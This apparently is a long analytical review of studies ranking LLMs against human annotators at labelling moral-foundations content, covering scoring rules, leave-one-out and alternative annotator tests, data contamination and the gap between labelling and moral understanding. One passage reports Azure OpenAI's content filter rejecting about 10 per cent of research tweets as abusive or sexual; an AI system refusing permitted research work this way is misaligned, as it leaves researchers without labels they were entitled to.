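GPT-5 mini, a current model at the time, is another exception to the top-quarter result. On the news texts, it ranks near the middle of the annotators on three of the five foundations.

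### Uncertainty in the ranks

Skorski and Landowska's tables give no uncertainty intervals for the scores or ranks. Computing them would have required extra work, such as refitting the model many times on random resamples of the texts.

The Reddit ranks are uncertain mainly because there were only six annotators. With so few, an LLM must place first or second to exceed the 75th percentile. Suppose an LLM were exactly average among all the people who could have been trained for this job, so that each annotator had an even chance of scoring below it. It would still outscore at least five of the six about 11 per cent of the time. To reach the 75th percentile on Twitter, it would have to outscore at least 17 of 23 annotators, which would happen by luck less than 2 per cent of the time. The Twitter ranks are therefore much better evidence that LLMs have an advantage over annotators of this kind.

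The LLMs' high ranks on several Reddit foundations all come from comparisons with the same six people, so they do not remove the problem. If those six happened to be unusually cautious annotators, they could trail the LLMs on every foundation.

The news corpus has plenty of annotators, but each supplied little data, with an average of 112 annotations per person, or about 22 for each foundation. A miss rate of around 50 per cent measured on 22 texts has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. Random errors of this size widen the spread of the annotators' scores, so some people appear much better or worse than they are.

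This tends to move a good model's rank towards the middle. Suppose the annotators' true balanced accuracies are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points, and a model scores 10 points above their average. The model then outscores about 98 per cent of the annotators. Adding normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 7 points to the annotators' scores would reduce this to about 88 per cent, without any change in ability. GPT-5 mini's middling ranks could understate its ability for this reason. They could also overstate it, because the statistical model has so few human labels per segment with which to detect an LLM's errors.

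### The expert case study

Some of the LLMs' false positives may be correct labels that the annotators missed. In a case study by Skorski and Landowska, an expert examined texts where the LLM had marked more moral foundations than the annotators, and agreed with the LLM on most of them.

One of the paper's example texts, about the French president, Emmanuel Macron, refers to an "Algerian dictator". Calling a ruler a dictator usually condemns how he holds power, so a reader could defend marking authority or fairness, though another could take the word as a description and mark neither. In an additional test, the output of one of Anthropic's models included doubts about whether the phrase was factually correct. The phrase's accuracy doesn't affect the label, because a false accusation is as much a moral judgement as a true one.

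The case study supports the idea that annotators miss moral content. That idea is consistent with their instructions, which warned them against speculating about what a writer meant, and with the statistical model's high estimates of their miss rates. It also gives a reason to think that the LLMs' real false positive rate is below the reported 16.1 per cent.

The expert's review cannot show whether the LLM or the annotators are better overall, because the researchers chose only texts where the LLM marked more moral content than the annotators did. The expert can find that the annotators missed something or that the LLM raised a false alarm, but not that the LLM missed something an annotator noticed.

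Texts of the latter kind are common. The July error rates imply that Claude Sonnet 4 applied the sanctity label to about 1,000 Reddit comments that no annotator gave that label, and did not apply it to about 1,300 that at least one annotator did. An expert who read only the 1,000 could agree with Claude's label every time, but that would reveal nothing about the 1,300.

A more informative test would draw texts at random from both groups and hide who gave each label. Otherwise, an expert who sees that a model has marked sanctity may search the text for a reason to agree, and ambiguous texts often contain one. The test would also need several experts, because people trained in the same theory disagree about these labels too.

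### The reversal between July and August

The July and August papers both tested Claude Sonnet 4 on the same 17,885 Reddit comments but reported very different false negative rates. The table also includes the longer July prompt, which Skórski and Landowska wrote partly to reduce false negatives.

| Foundation | July, simple prompt | July, longer prompt | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 31.6% | 25.6% | 5.3% |
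| Loyalty | 53.5% | 44.6% | 8.7% |
| Sanctity | 69.5% | 60.5% | 7.9% |

False positive rates changed much less. The largest change discussed here was for loyalty, a rise from 10.0 per cent with the simple July prompt to 19.5 per cent in August.

Changing the reference standard can produce most of this pattern even if the model's answers stay the same. In the earlier invented example, where 5 per cent of texts are truly positive, the inclusive rule raises the model's apparent miss rate from 10 to 67 per cent but its false positive rate only from 15 to 16 per cent.

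The two rates change by such different amounts because positives are rare. Texts that an annotator marked by mistake can outnumber the real positives but are only a small share of the negatives, so adding them to the negatives or removing them hardly changes the false positive rate. The invented example roughly matches the published drop for sanctity, from 69.5 to 7.9 per cent.

The model's own vote strengthens the effect, because it can decide the label when only one of three annotators marked a text. Most such texts that the model left unmarked therefore don't count as misses.

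### Changes in Claude's answers

The reference standard cannot explain the whole difference between the July and August figures, because Claude's answers also changed. The July figures for loyalty imply that, with the simple prompt, Claude marked about 14 per cent of the Reddit comments, or roughly 2,500. In August, it marked 19.5 per cent of the negatives and 91.3 per cent of the positives, so it must have marked more than 19.5 per cent of all comments. That is at least 3,490, or about 1,000 more than in July.

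This comparison holds even though the August error rates are estimates. The Dawid–Skene model divides an annotator's marks into correct and wrong ones, and the two parts add up to the number of texts the annotator marked, apart from a tiny adjustment for the priors. Uncertainty about which comments express loyalty does not change how many Claude marked.

The most likely cause is a difference in the prompts. The July paper does not print either of its prompts, so the simple one may not match the short prompt in the August paper. Wording can have an effect of the right size, since Claude marked loyalty in about 22 per cent of comments with the longer July prompt. The August figures imply almost the same share, 23 per cent, if loyalty is present in 5 per cent of comments.

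Under the inclusive rule, moving from the simple to the longer July prompt lowered the loyalty miss rate by 9 points, from 53.5 to 44.6 per cent. The August rate was another 36 points lower, although Claude marked a similar share of comments. If the August answers resembled those to the longer July prompt, about a fifth of the total drop came from Claude marking more comments and the rest from the change in the reference standard, including the effect of Claude's own vote. Rescoring the stored August answers under the inclusive rule would replace this estimate with an exact figure.

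### Scoring annotators by the July standard

The July paper compared the LLMs with a trained classifier rather than with individual annotators. An LLM can be worse than the classifier and still be better than the average annotator.

The annotators' miss rates under the July standard can be estimated for Twitter. Under the inclusive rule, every text an annotator marks counts as positive, so an annotator's recall is the share of texts they mark divided by the share that at least one person marks. For care, these shares are 20.4 and 40.6 per cent, so the average annotator misses about half of the positives. The estimates are approximate because the shares come from two papers that prepared the corpus separately.

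| Foundation | Average annotator's misses | Claude Sonnet 4's misses, simple July prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 50% | 25% |
| Fairness | 47% | 32% |
| Loyalty | 56% | 68% |
| Authority | 57% | 58% |
| Sanctity | 58% | 65% |
| Average | 54% | 50% |

Even under the standard that made LLMs seem to miss so much moral content, Claude missed slightly less than the average annotator. The annotators also had an advantage, because their own votes helped define the positives and Claude's did not. The July results showed that Claude misses much of what three or four people find between them, and that a classifier trained on those people's labels finds more of it, but they did not show that Claude misses more than one person does.

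The table also shows that Claude was far ahead of the annotators on care and fairness but behind them on loyalty and sanctity, a difference that the August averages hide. In August, Claude appears to miss very little loyalty or sanctity content. Its weakness on these two foundations in the table may come largely from the scoring, because the inclusive rule inflates misses most for rare foundations, and the annotators' own votes partly offset this effect in their scores. A leave-one-out comparison on the July answers would help to settle this.

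Claude's lower miss rates came with false alarms. With the simple prompt, it wrongly marked between 8 and 34 per cent of the negative tweets, depending on the foundation. An annotator's false positive rate is zero by definition under the inclusive rule, so the July standard cannot be used to measure how many false alarms people raise.

### Stated limitations and later models

Skorski and Landowska note that they tested only English texts and yes-or-no answers within moral foundations theory, so their results do not cover cultural differences or how strongly a text expresses a foundation. For example, a mild complaint about queue-jumping and a denunciation of slavery both count as one positive for fairness. They also note that the corpora cover only the sources that were available and date from 2016 to 2022, and that topics and slang have changed since then.

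Another limitation is that some AI services refuse to process texts with moral content. In additional experiments, Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models, rejected about 10 per cent of the Twitter data as abusive or sexual, which would be almost 3,400 tweets in the full corpus. These refusals affect the model's score however researchers handle them. Leaving the tweets out means testing the model on a milder collection than the annotators read, and if each refusal is counted as "false", the content filter's decision is recorded as the model's failure to recognise moral content.

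The ranking also covers models from a short period. DeepSeek-V3 came out in December 2024, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4 in spring 2025, and GPT-5 mini that August. The November version of the paper still names the same three main models, whose developers have since released newer ones. Later work does not update the ranking. Fu and Rizoiu's 2026 comparison of classifiers, for example, uses the older GPT-4o mini and does not rank it against individual annotators. A newer model could recognise more moral content and still rank lower if it also found moral content in more texts where the annotators saw none.

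## What a rank against annotators measures

Researchers build a reference standard by pooling several annotators' answers, which cancels out many individual mistakes. A model that can predict the pooled answer will match it more often than most individual annotators do, even if it recognises no moral content that the annotators as a group miss.

### The advantage of an average

Suppose annotators judge whether each text expresses a given moral foundation, and each is right for 80 per cent of texts, independently of the others. The majority of five annotators is then right for 94.2 per cent of texts. A sixth annotator matches this majority when both are right or both are wrong, which happens for 0.8 × 0.942 + 0.2 × 0.058 = 77 per cent of texts. The majority of a second panel of five equally accurate annotators matches the first panel's majority for 0.942² + 0.058² = 89 per cent.

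The last column of the table adds a shared bias, which makes every annotator wrong 80 per cent of the time on the same tenth of the texts, such as those that mention the police.

| Who is compared with the majority of five | Match, independent mistakes | Match, with a shared habit |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 77% | 77% |
| Majority of three other annotators | 85% | 85% |
| Majority of five other annotators | 89% | 89% |
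| Someone who is always right | 94% | 85% |

Given enough texts, an LLM that matched the majority 89 per cent of the time would rank above all of these annotators. It would need to read well enough to answer as a typical group would, but without any insight beyond the group's. When the annotators share the habit, a marker that copies the group even outscores someone who is always right.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) prove in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* that if researchers score a model and an annotator on each text by how many of the other annotators gave the same answer, the model's best strategy is to predict the majority vote. A model that always predicted the majority would score at least as well as any individual annotator on every text.

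LLMs learn from the writing of very many people, so they may tend to give a typical reader's answer. A high rank could reflect that tendency or a real advantage over the annotators. The top-quarter ranks in Skorski and Landowska's August paper are ambiguous in the same way, because the Dawid–Skene model also pools the annotators' answers.

### Scoring each annotator against the others

In a leave-one-out comparison, researchers set one annotator aside, form the labels from the other annotators' answers, and score both that annotator and the model against those labels. The labels therefore include neither the annotator's answers nor the model's. The researchers repeat this for every annotator.

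This makes a large difference in the earlier invented example with 200 positives among 1,000 texts. When the inclusive rule counted the annotator's own vote, the annotator had a balanced accuracy of 74 per cent and the far better model had 71. When the labels come only from the other two annotators, the annotator has 63 per cent and the model 72. Even so, both scores are below the true ones of 73 and 88, because labels from two people contain many mistakes.

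Bulla, De Giorgis and colleagues (2025) used this design on the Reddit corpus in *Large Language Models meet moral values*. They started with 5,366 comments about everyday life and kept 2,837, after dropping comments with only one annotator, answers from annotators who were unsure, and comments labelled both non-moral and with a moral foundation, which they considered ambiguous. They left out French politics because the annotators agreed too little. They also prepared a set on US politics, where every model did worse, but they report the comparison with people only for everyday life. The results therefore apply to the clearer part of the corpus.

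The best of the six LLMs was OpenAI's GPT-4, which dates from 2023. Several generations of models have followed it, so its scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

The researchers prompted each model in two ways. In the single prompt, they asked whether a comment had moral content and which foundations it expressed. In the double prompt, they asked the first question separately, then asked the second only if the answer was yes. The table shows F1 for individual foundations. The averages give more weight to annotators with more data. The last two columns compare GPT-4 with the best annotator for each foundation, using only the comments that annotator labelled.

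| Foundation | Average annotator | GPT-4, single prompt | GPT-4, double prompt | Best annotator | GPT-4 on the best annotator's comments, double prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Fairness | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Loyalty | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Authority | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| Sanctity | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
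| Overall | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.69 |

GPT-4 scored 0.66 with the double prompt and 0.56 with the single prompt, while the average annotator scored 0.59. The researchers compared the prompts on the same comments they used to compare GPT-4 with people, so choosing the better prompt afterwards somewhat overstates the model's performance. GPT-4's lead with the double prompt also shrinks, to 0.60 against 0.57, if every annotator counts equally.

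GPT-4 fell slightly behind the best annotators overall. It did about as well as they did on care and fairness but worse on the three rarer foundations, where the scores seem to depend on very few comments. For authority, every recall in the results is a multiple of a quarter, which suggests that the best annotator's set contained only four positives. That person found all four and wrongly marked four others, for an F1 of 0.67. GPT-4 found three of the four, and a 95 per cent interval for its recall would run from about 30 to 95 per cent. By the same reasoning, there were about 18 positives for loyalty and 14 for sanctity. The highest scorer of six on so little data also tends to be someone who was lucky, so the best annotators' real lead is probably smaller than it looks.

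GPT-4 had a lower F1 than the annotators (0.81 against 0.84) but a higher accuracy (0.94 against 0.88) at judging whether a comment had any moral content. Much of this discrepancy comes from the comparison with one annotator, who left most of the moral comments unlabelled. As a result, nearly all the comments in this comparison had no moral content. GPT-4 classified 97 per cent of the comments in this comparison correctly, but its few errors reduced its F1 to 0.20, while the annotator had an F1 of 0.67. GPT-4 had the higher F1 in four of the other five comparisons, and its simple average over those five was 0.91, against 0.82 for the annotators.

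Bulla and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 does well because the standard is an average of human judgements, which GPT-4's predictions may resemble more closely than a single person's do. They offer this explanation because it seems odd for a tool to outperform people at detecting human values, when people's judgement is correct by definition. The explanation is modest and plausible, but elsewhere in the paper they go further and suggest that LLMs can reliably "identify and understand" moral content, which the comparison does not test.

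Their rule for combining answers also varies from comment to comment. Each comment had at least three annotators, and a label was positive if at least 50 per cent of the remaining annotators chose it. One vote is therefore enough when two remain, which is the inclusive rule, but two votes are needed when three remain. Skorski and Landowska criticise the study for using strict majority voting, but that does not describe comments with only two remaining annotators. They also object that the leave-one-out ranking is not statistically robust. This is a reasonable complaint with six annotators, but it applies equally to their own Reddit ranks, which come from a group of the same size.

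### How the choice of score can reverse the order

A model can rank above an annotator on one score and below on another, even if their answers and the reference standard stay the same, because the scores weight misses and false alarms differently. Suppose 100 of 2,000 texts (5 per cent) express sanctity. A model finds 90 of them and wrongly marks 285 of the other 1,900 texts (15 per cent). An annotator finds 50 and wrongly marks 95 (5 per cent).

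| Score | Model | Annotator | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.875 | 0.725 | model |
| Precision | 0.24 | 0.34 | annotator |
| F1 | 0.38 | 0.41 | annotator |
| Plain accuracy | 0.85 | 0.93 | annotator |

With these error rates, at any prevalence of the foundation, the model has higher balanced accuracy and the annotator has higher precision. The model scores higher than the annotator on F1 only when prevalence exceeds about 7 per cent, and on plain accuracy only when it exceeds 20 per cent.

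These thresholds fall within the range found in real data. On Reddit, for example, if a positive label requires the agreement of at least half of the annotators, sanctity, loyalty and authority fall below 7 per cent and care falls above it. If the error rates were the same for all four, the annotator would have the higher F1 on the first three and the model would have the higher F1 on care. A reader could mistake this for a difference in how well the model understands the foundations.

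The August ranks are based on balanced accuracy. At 5 per cent prevalence, one miss lowers that score as much as 19 false alarms do, a weighting few researchers would choose deliberately.

The right score depends on what the labels are for. If people will check every marked text, recall matters most, because reviewers can remove false alarms but cannot recover texts they never see. They do have to read more texts with the model (375 to find 90 positives) than with the annotator (145 to find 50).

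Precision matters more when nobody checks the marked texts, for example when a website hides them automatically or a researcher uses them as a sample of sanctity language. Three-quarters of the model's sample would not express sanctity, compared with two-thirds of the annotator's, so neither sample would be good enough for most purposes.

A researcher who wants to know how common sanctity is needs a different approach. The model marks 18.75 per cent of the texts and the annotator 7.25 per cent, while the true figure is 5 per cent. If the error rates are known, either count can give the right answer:

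prevalence = (share marked − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

For the model this is (0.1875 − 0.15) / (0.90 − 0.15) = 0.05. Good error-rate estimates therefore matter more here than a high rank.

F1 is a compromise for someone who wants to find the positive texts and keep false positives out of the marked set, but doesn't care about texts correctly left unmarked. Accuracy suits cases where a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, which is rarely true when searching for something uncommon.

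Stating the trade-off directly is often clearer. The model has 40 fewer misses than the annotator but 190 more false alarms, so it is the better choice if a miss is more than 190 / 40 = 4.75 times as bad as a false alarm. That might be true for a team looking for threats, but probably not for one compiling textbook examples.

### The alternative annotator test

Even with a suitable score, a researcher still has to decide how high is high enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror designed their test for people who are considering an LLM in place of another human annotator. It combines the leave-one-out design with a significance test:

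1. Set one annotator aside.
2. For each text that this person labelled, find the share of the remaining annotators who gave the same answer as this person, and the share who gave the same answer as the LLM.
3. Calculate the percentage of texts on which the LLM's share is at least as high as the annotator's, and the percentage on which the annotator's is at least as high as the LLM's. Ties count for both.
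4. Test whether the LLM's percentage is significantly higher than the annotator's percentage minus a margin.
5. Repeat this for every annotator, and correct for the number of tests so that, on average, at most 5 per cent of the LLM's wins are false.
6. The LLM passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

The margin allows for the LLM being cheaper and faster. Calderon and colleagues suggest 20 percentage points when the annotators are experts, 15 when they are skilled (including trained undergraduates), and 10 when they are crowd workers or others with low reliability. They recommend at least three annotators and say that 50 to 100 texts are enough in most cases. With fewer than 30 texts, the usual t-test is unreliable, and researchers should use a test that does not assume a normal distribution.

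Suppose an LLM and a trained student label 100 texts. They are equally close to the other annotators on 85, the student is closer on nine, and the LLM is closer on six. Counting ties for both, the student scores 94 per cent and the LLM scores 91. With a margin of 15 points, the LLM wins if its score is significantly above 79 per cent, which it is (p is about 0.001). The LLM was slightly further from the group than the student was, so it would not win without the margin.

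Passing therefore means that the LLM is an acceptable substitute given its lower cost, not that it is better than people. For claims that an LLM outperforms people, Calderon and colleagues require a margin of zero and gold labels, which are correct answers established by a rigorous process such as expert consensus or an exam's answer key. They also warn against comparing a model only with the human average. If three people score 80, 80 and 20 on an exam and a model scores 70, the model beats the average of 60 but only one of the three people.

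The test covered ten data sets and included models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. On nine of the data sets, at least one model passed with some form of prompting. None of the ten used moral foundations. The closest was a set of yes-or-no questions about how news articles frame climate change, and some of those questions were about moral framing. The four commercial models beat all four annotators on this set, but the main results do not separate the moral questions from the rest.

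### Ties and rare foundations

When a foundation is rare, a program that always answers false can pass the basic version of the test. If only 2 per cent of comments express sanctity, for example, the program ties with the annotators on nearly every comment.

Something close to this happened in one of the ten data sets, where experts rated machine-written summaries from 1 to 5. For factual consistency, they gave the top rating 89 per cent of the time. Mistral-7B, a small model that also gave mostly top ratings, matched or beat an expert on 87 per cent of the summaries, while other models did so on about 45 per cent. Yet across all the qualities the experts rated, the correlation between its ratings and theirs was only 0.12. Its high score apparently came from giving top ratings as often as the experts did, rather than from telling good summaries from bad ones.

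Calderon and colleagues propose giving more weight to texts with the rarer label, so that positives and negatives count equally overall. This stops a program that always answers false from passing, but it makes the result depend on a handful of positives. By their formula, 100 texts with two positives carry only as much information as about eight equally weighted texts, and matching 100 equally weighted texts would take nearly 1,300 at that prevalence. The advice that 50 to 100 texts are enough should not be applied to sanctity or loyalty without a similar calculation.

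### A version for changing groups of annotators

Many collections have a different set of annotators for each text. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor that does not require a record of who gave which label. The test repeatedly draws a random sample of texts, with three human labels for each. It replaces one of the three with the LLM's label and uses Krippendorff's alpha to compare agreement before and after the replacement. The LLM passes if agreement falls by no more than a small margin in at least 95 per cent of the samples.

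The margin is 10 per cent of the human disagreement, or 0.1 × (1 − alpha). If alpha among the human annotators is 0.38, the margin is 0.062, so alpha has to stay above about 0.32 when the LLM is included.

The study covered 18 LLMs and 20 data sets, in 201 pairings of a model and a data set. With a prompt to reason step by step, the LLM passed in 71 pairings (35 per cent). The number rose to 95 (47 per cent) when each model used the best of up to five prompting methods, though some of the extra passes may be luck, since more attempts give more chances to pass. Whether a model passed depended mainly on the task. All 11 models tested on one set of restaurant reviews passed, while none passed on a set about persuasion.

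In Scruples, a data set of moral judgements, agreement among people was 0.38. It rose to 0.45 when Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced one person, was 0.39 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, and fell to between 0.08 and 0.27 with the six small open models. So at least one recent model agreed with people about morality more than they agreed with each other. The averaging effect would produce this result, which occurred in 49 of the 71 passes across all the data sets.

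Omar and colleagues state that their test rewards agreement with what the annotators share. They simulated a larger and a smaller group of annotators with different views, and found that an LLM that followed the larger group usually passed, while one that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated. Researchers who want to preserve different moral perspectives can run the test separately within each group, or use a stricter version that also fails an LLM for making the labels too uniform. Both options seem worth considering for moral content, where Ren and colleagues found that much of the disagreement reflects stable differences between annotators.

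Some evidence suggests that passing also tracks accuracy where a correct answer exists. Human annotators labelling a set of small photographs with known subjects were right 94 per cent of the time on average. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least that accurate passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. Moral labels cannot be checked against known answers, and people labelling photographs of cats and lorries probably share fewer blind spots than students who trained together to label sanctity.

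The test also needs a minimum level of agreement among human annotators. In simulations, a model that answered at random could pass when alpha was below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when alpha is below 0.2. Some moral labels may not reach this level. Hoover and colleagues' kappa for purity in hateful tweets was 0.10, although kappa and alpha are not identical. Golazizian and colleagues' 24 annotators had a kappa of 0.26 on whether posts were moral, which would be just above the minimum.

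Neither paper applies its test to the moral foundations corpora. The Twitter and Reddit corpora would suit both tests, because most of their texts have at least three labels and each annotator labelled many texts. The news texts would not, because most segments have only one label.

### Choosing and treating the annotators fairly

A human baseline is the score that people get on the same task, and its meaning depends on who those people were and how they worked. Calderon and colleagues recommend using experts where possible, because experts' collective answers are the most authoritative. They warn that a researcher could make an LLM look good by choosing weak annotators, and acknowledge that their own procedure cannot fully prevent this. They therefore ask researchers to describe the annotators' expertise, training and instructions, report how much the annotators agreed with each other, and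 publish each annotator's labels.

Skorski and Landowska call the Twitter and Reddit annotators experts. Most were trained undergraduates, so a rank in the top quarter means a model did better than most of a small group of students. Beating specialists in moral psychology would be a stronger result. When only one specialist is available, Calderon and colleagues suggest treating that person's labels as the standard and testing whether the LLM or the ordinary annotators match them more closely.

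An LLM's rank against annotators depends on their effort as well as their expertise. A student who has labelled thousands of comments gets tired, while an LLM does not. This is an advantage of the LLM for a researcher who wants cheap labels, but it makes it harder to tell whether people can recognise moral content, because a tired annotator's misses reflect working conditions more than ability. Researchers could separate fatigue from ability by giving annotators a small batch with plenty of time, or by asking them to label some texts again weeks later. If annotators often change their answers, slips probably explain many of their misses.

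The LLM and the annotators should also get the same instructions and the same number of attempts. Researchers can give the LLM the annotators' guide or give the annotators the LLM's short prompt, and ideally they would try both. They should choose the prompt on one set of texts and make the comparison on another. If they use labelled examples to adjust a model to the annotators' habits, they could also show the annotators examples of the group's decisions.

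The most direct way to deal with the averaging effect is to combine people's answers as well. Researchers could score the model alongside the majority votes of panels of three or five annotators, comparing them all with the answers of annotators outside the panels. In the example at the start of this section, a model that matched the standard 85 per cent of the time would do as well as a panel of three. This method requires many labels per text. The large corpora lack them, but in Golazizian and colleagues' collection all 24 annotators labelled every post.

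Every such comparison needs a confidence interval around the difference between the model and the annotators. Randomly resampling the texts shows how much the difference depends on which texts the researchers used. If they want to generalise to other annotators, they also have to resample the annotators. With only six people, that interval will be wide however many comments each person labelled.

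### Test texts that a model may have seen

A model may do well on a public data set because its training data included the texts or even their labels. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their own experiments and reduced it by using mostly recent and little-known data sets, including one available only on request.

This risk is greater for the moral foundations corpora. The Twitter corpus came out in 2020 and the Reddit corpus in 2022, before any of the models in the August ranking. A model that had memorised some of the labels would rank higher because it would reproduce the annotators' judgements, including their mistakes. Training on the texts without the labels could also help a model. The Reddit annotators read each comment without the post it replied to, whereas a model's training data might have included the whole discussion.

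Bulla and colleagues describe their method as needing no training on labelled data. They did none themselves, but they could not know what OpenAI had included in GPT-4's training data. To find out how much this matters, researchers could collect posts written after the model's training data ends and have people label them under the same guide. If the model's lead over the annotators is much smaller on these posts than on equally difficult old ones, memory probably explains part of its rank.

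## From recognising moral content to understanding morality

A high rank against annotators can look like evidence that a model understands morality. Written out, the argument runs:

1. The model labels moral content as well as people do.
2. Labelling moral content that well requires a grasp of moral concepts.
3. Therefore, the model understands morality.

The first premise is only partly true, because the models' ranks in the August paper vary with the corpus and the foundation. The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premises, because someone can grasp the concept of loyalty well enough to tell which acts are loyal without knowing when loyalty should give way to honesty. The argument needs either a third premise, that grasping moral concepts is enough for understanding morality, or a weaker conclusion.

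Kozminski University presents a popular form of the argument in an article asking whether AI has a "better conscience" than people. The article refers to the "moral intelligence" of AI systems and mentions headlines in Luxembourg about AI being better than humans on moral issues. It concludes that AI has no conscience, because AI feels no guilt, shame or empathy and has only learned statistical patterns from human data. But it also claims that language models absorb "our best moral intuitions". The labels cannot show this, because a model that marks sanctity in a hateful tweet has found a value that someone expressed, whether or not that value is good.

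The full title of Skorski and Landowska's August paper invites the same inference by calling the study an evaluation of LLMs' "moral values understanding". In July they had drawn the opposite conclusion, inferring limits in moral reasoning from missed labels. Both arguments assume that how well a model labels moral content shows how well it understands or reasons about morality.

### Four abilities

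The word "understanding" can cover at least four abilities. The table applies them to an invented post: "Jenna told the boss that her best friend had faked the safety checks. Some friend."

| Ability | What it involves here |
|---|---|
| Recognising a value in a text | Marking loyalty, because the writer blames Jenna for betraying a friend |
| Giving the right reasons | Pointing to the sarcastic blame in "Some friend", not just to the word "friend" |
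| Judging what is right | Deciding whether Jenna did wrong, given that faked checks put people in danger |
| Acting on the judgement | Reporting faked checks, or refusing to help hide them, when the case arises |

People can have some of these abilities without the others. A fraudster may be good at recognising which appeals to loyalty will move a victim. A kind person may judge well but explain the judgement badly. An employee may be certain that the checks should be reported and still keep quiet. The annotation studies test only the first ability, and their true-or-false format cannot test the second.

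In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues draw a related distinction between moral performance, the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence, the ability to do so on the basis of morally relevant considerations. In labelling, a model performs well if it marks loyalty in the post about Jenna, and it is competent if it does so because the writer blames her for betraying a friend.

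The distinction matters most in untested cases, where a model that relies on the right considerations should cope but one that relies on a cue will fail if the cue is missing. An article from the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the *Nature* paper's co-authors works, gives the example of letting a model decide who receives an organ transplant. It quotes the paper's claim that competence is probably "the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale".

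### How a model could label well without grasping the concepts

The second premise fails if a model can score highly in some other way, such as by relying on words and topics that often accompany a foundation. Suppose that 80 per cent of the texts that express care mention suffering, and that 10 per cent of the other texts do too. A program that labels every text that mentions suffering as expressing care would have a balanced accuracy of 85 per cent, which is above the LLMs' average in the August paper. Real cues are less tidy, but the example shows that a score alone cannot rule out that a model relies on them.

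The Twitter corpus makes this route easier than in ordinary text, because Hoover and colleagues used seed words to find tweets with moral language. A model could also do well by predicting what a typical annotator would mark, or by remembering labels from its training data.

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, compare this problem with mathematics. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to mathematical questions would reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller. It would match people's answers better than a mathematician would but be worse at mathematics. The comparison is less exact for moral labels, since annotators' answers are the best available evidence of what a text expresses to readers, but it applies fully to the habits that annotators share.

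### Matching labels with different reasons

If labelling well required the right grasp of moral concepts, we might expect models that match people's labels to match their reasons too. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) tested this with moral verdicts in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*. They chose 500 short items from ETHICS, a public collection of moral scenarios, taking 100 from each of its five parts. The parts cover everyday wrongdoing, excuses for not doing one's duty, claims about what someone deserves, comparisons of overall welfare, and character traits.

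Three people from a group of five labelled each item, and seven models labelled every item under similar instructions. For the first three parts, people and models also chose reasons from fixed lists. For example, when they judged an everyday act wrong, they could pick one or more of ten principles, including harm, truthfulness, promise-keeping and respect.

The three leading models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, matched the annotators' majority verdict on 88 to 89 per cent of the items, but reasons matched much less often. When people and models could choose several principles, Machidon and colleagues measured agreement by Jaccard overlap, the number of principles both chose divided by the number either chose. For example, if one picks harm and respect and the other picks harm and justice, the overlap is one in three. When they could choose only one reason, agreement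 was the share of pairs that chose the same one.

| Reasons | Annotators with one another | Leading models with one another | Annotators with models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday wrongdoing: principles (overlap) | 0.420 | 0.687 | 0.350 |
| Excuses: principles (overlap) | 0.265 | 0.478 | 0.235 |
| Excuses: what is wrong or right with the excuse (share of pairs) | 0.632 | 0.767 | 0.537 |
| Desert: kind of reason (share of pairs) | 0.727 | 0.760 | 0.648 |

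These figures are weak evidence against the models, because annotators agreed with one another on reasons only slightly more often than they agreed with the models. The last column also pools all seven models, including four smaller open ones that agreed less with one another on reasons, so the leading models may be closer to people than that column indicates.

The better evidence is that models consistently prefer different reasons from those annotators prefer. In the part about excuses, annotators most often classed an excuse as irrelevant to the duty (37.9 per cent of choices), while the leading models (57.0 per cent) and the open models (55.8 per cent) most often classed it as morally wrong. Annotators cited promise-keeping more than any other principle for these items (26.9 per cent), and the models cited it far less.

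In one item, the question is "Aren't you supposed to pay with cash at the toll booth?" and the excuse is "No because I stole this car." All the annotators and models rejected the excuse. Two of the three annotators called it irrelevant, the third chose a different label, and all the models called it morally wrong. Both "irrelevant" and "morally wrong" are reasonable answers. Some of the models' answers to another item are harder to defend. Asked about walking the dog soon, someone replies that they walked him yesterday. All three annotators called this irrelevant, but several models called it morally wrong, treating a weak excuse as a misdeed.

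Some differences in reasons came with different verdicts. In the part about desert, annotators chose "deserved" for 52.0 per cent of their reasons, compared with 44.0 per cent for the leading models. But these models disagreed with the majority verdict on 12 to 18 per cent of those items, and someone who rejects a claim will naturally choose "not deserved". For excuses, the leading models disagreed with the majority on only 6 to 12 per cent of items, so different verdicts probably explain much less of the gap in reasons there.

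Label agreement was also a poor guide to how closely a model's reasons resembled people's. Claude and Gemini agreed with the majority almost equally well, but Gemini's choice of reasons differed considerably more from the annotators'.

Machidon and colleagues call these reasons "expressed" grounds because a model's stated reason may have played no part in its verdict. The five annotators shared a broadly Central European background, and the researchers chose items that seemed to need moral thought, so the figures could differ with other annotators or items.

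The study concerns verdicts about right and wrong, while the annotation studies look at values expressed in a text. A foundation label already names a kind of moral concern, so it is closer to a reason in this study than to a verdict. The equivalent test for labelling would compare the words that lead people to a label with those that lead models to it. The annotators of *MFTCXplain* highlighted such words, so researchers already have some of the data for this test.

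### Scenarios with irrelevant detail

Another way to test the second premise is to change a text's wording or surroundings without changing its moral content. Kilov and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which simple rewording of this kind reversed models' ethical verdicts. Their own experiments examine whether models can identify what is morally relevant when nobody has pointed it out to them.

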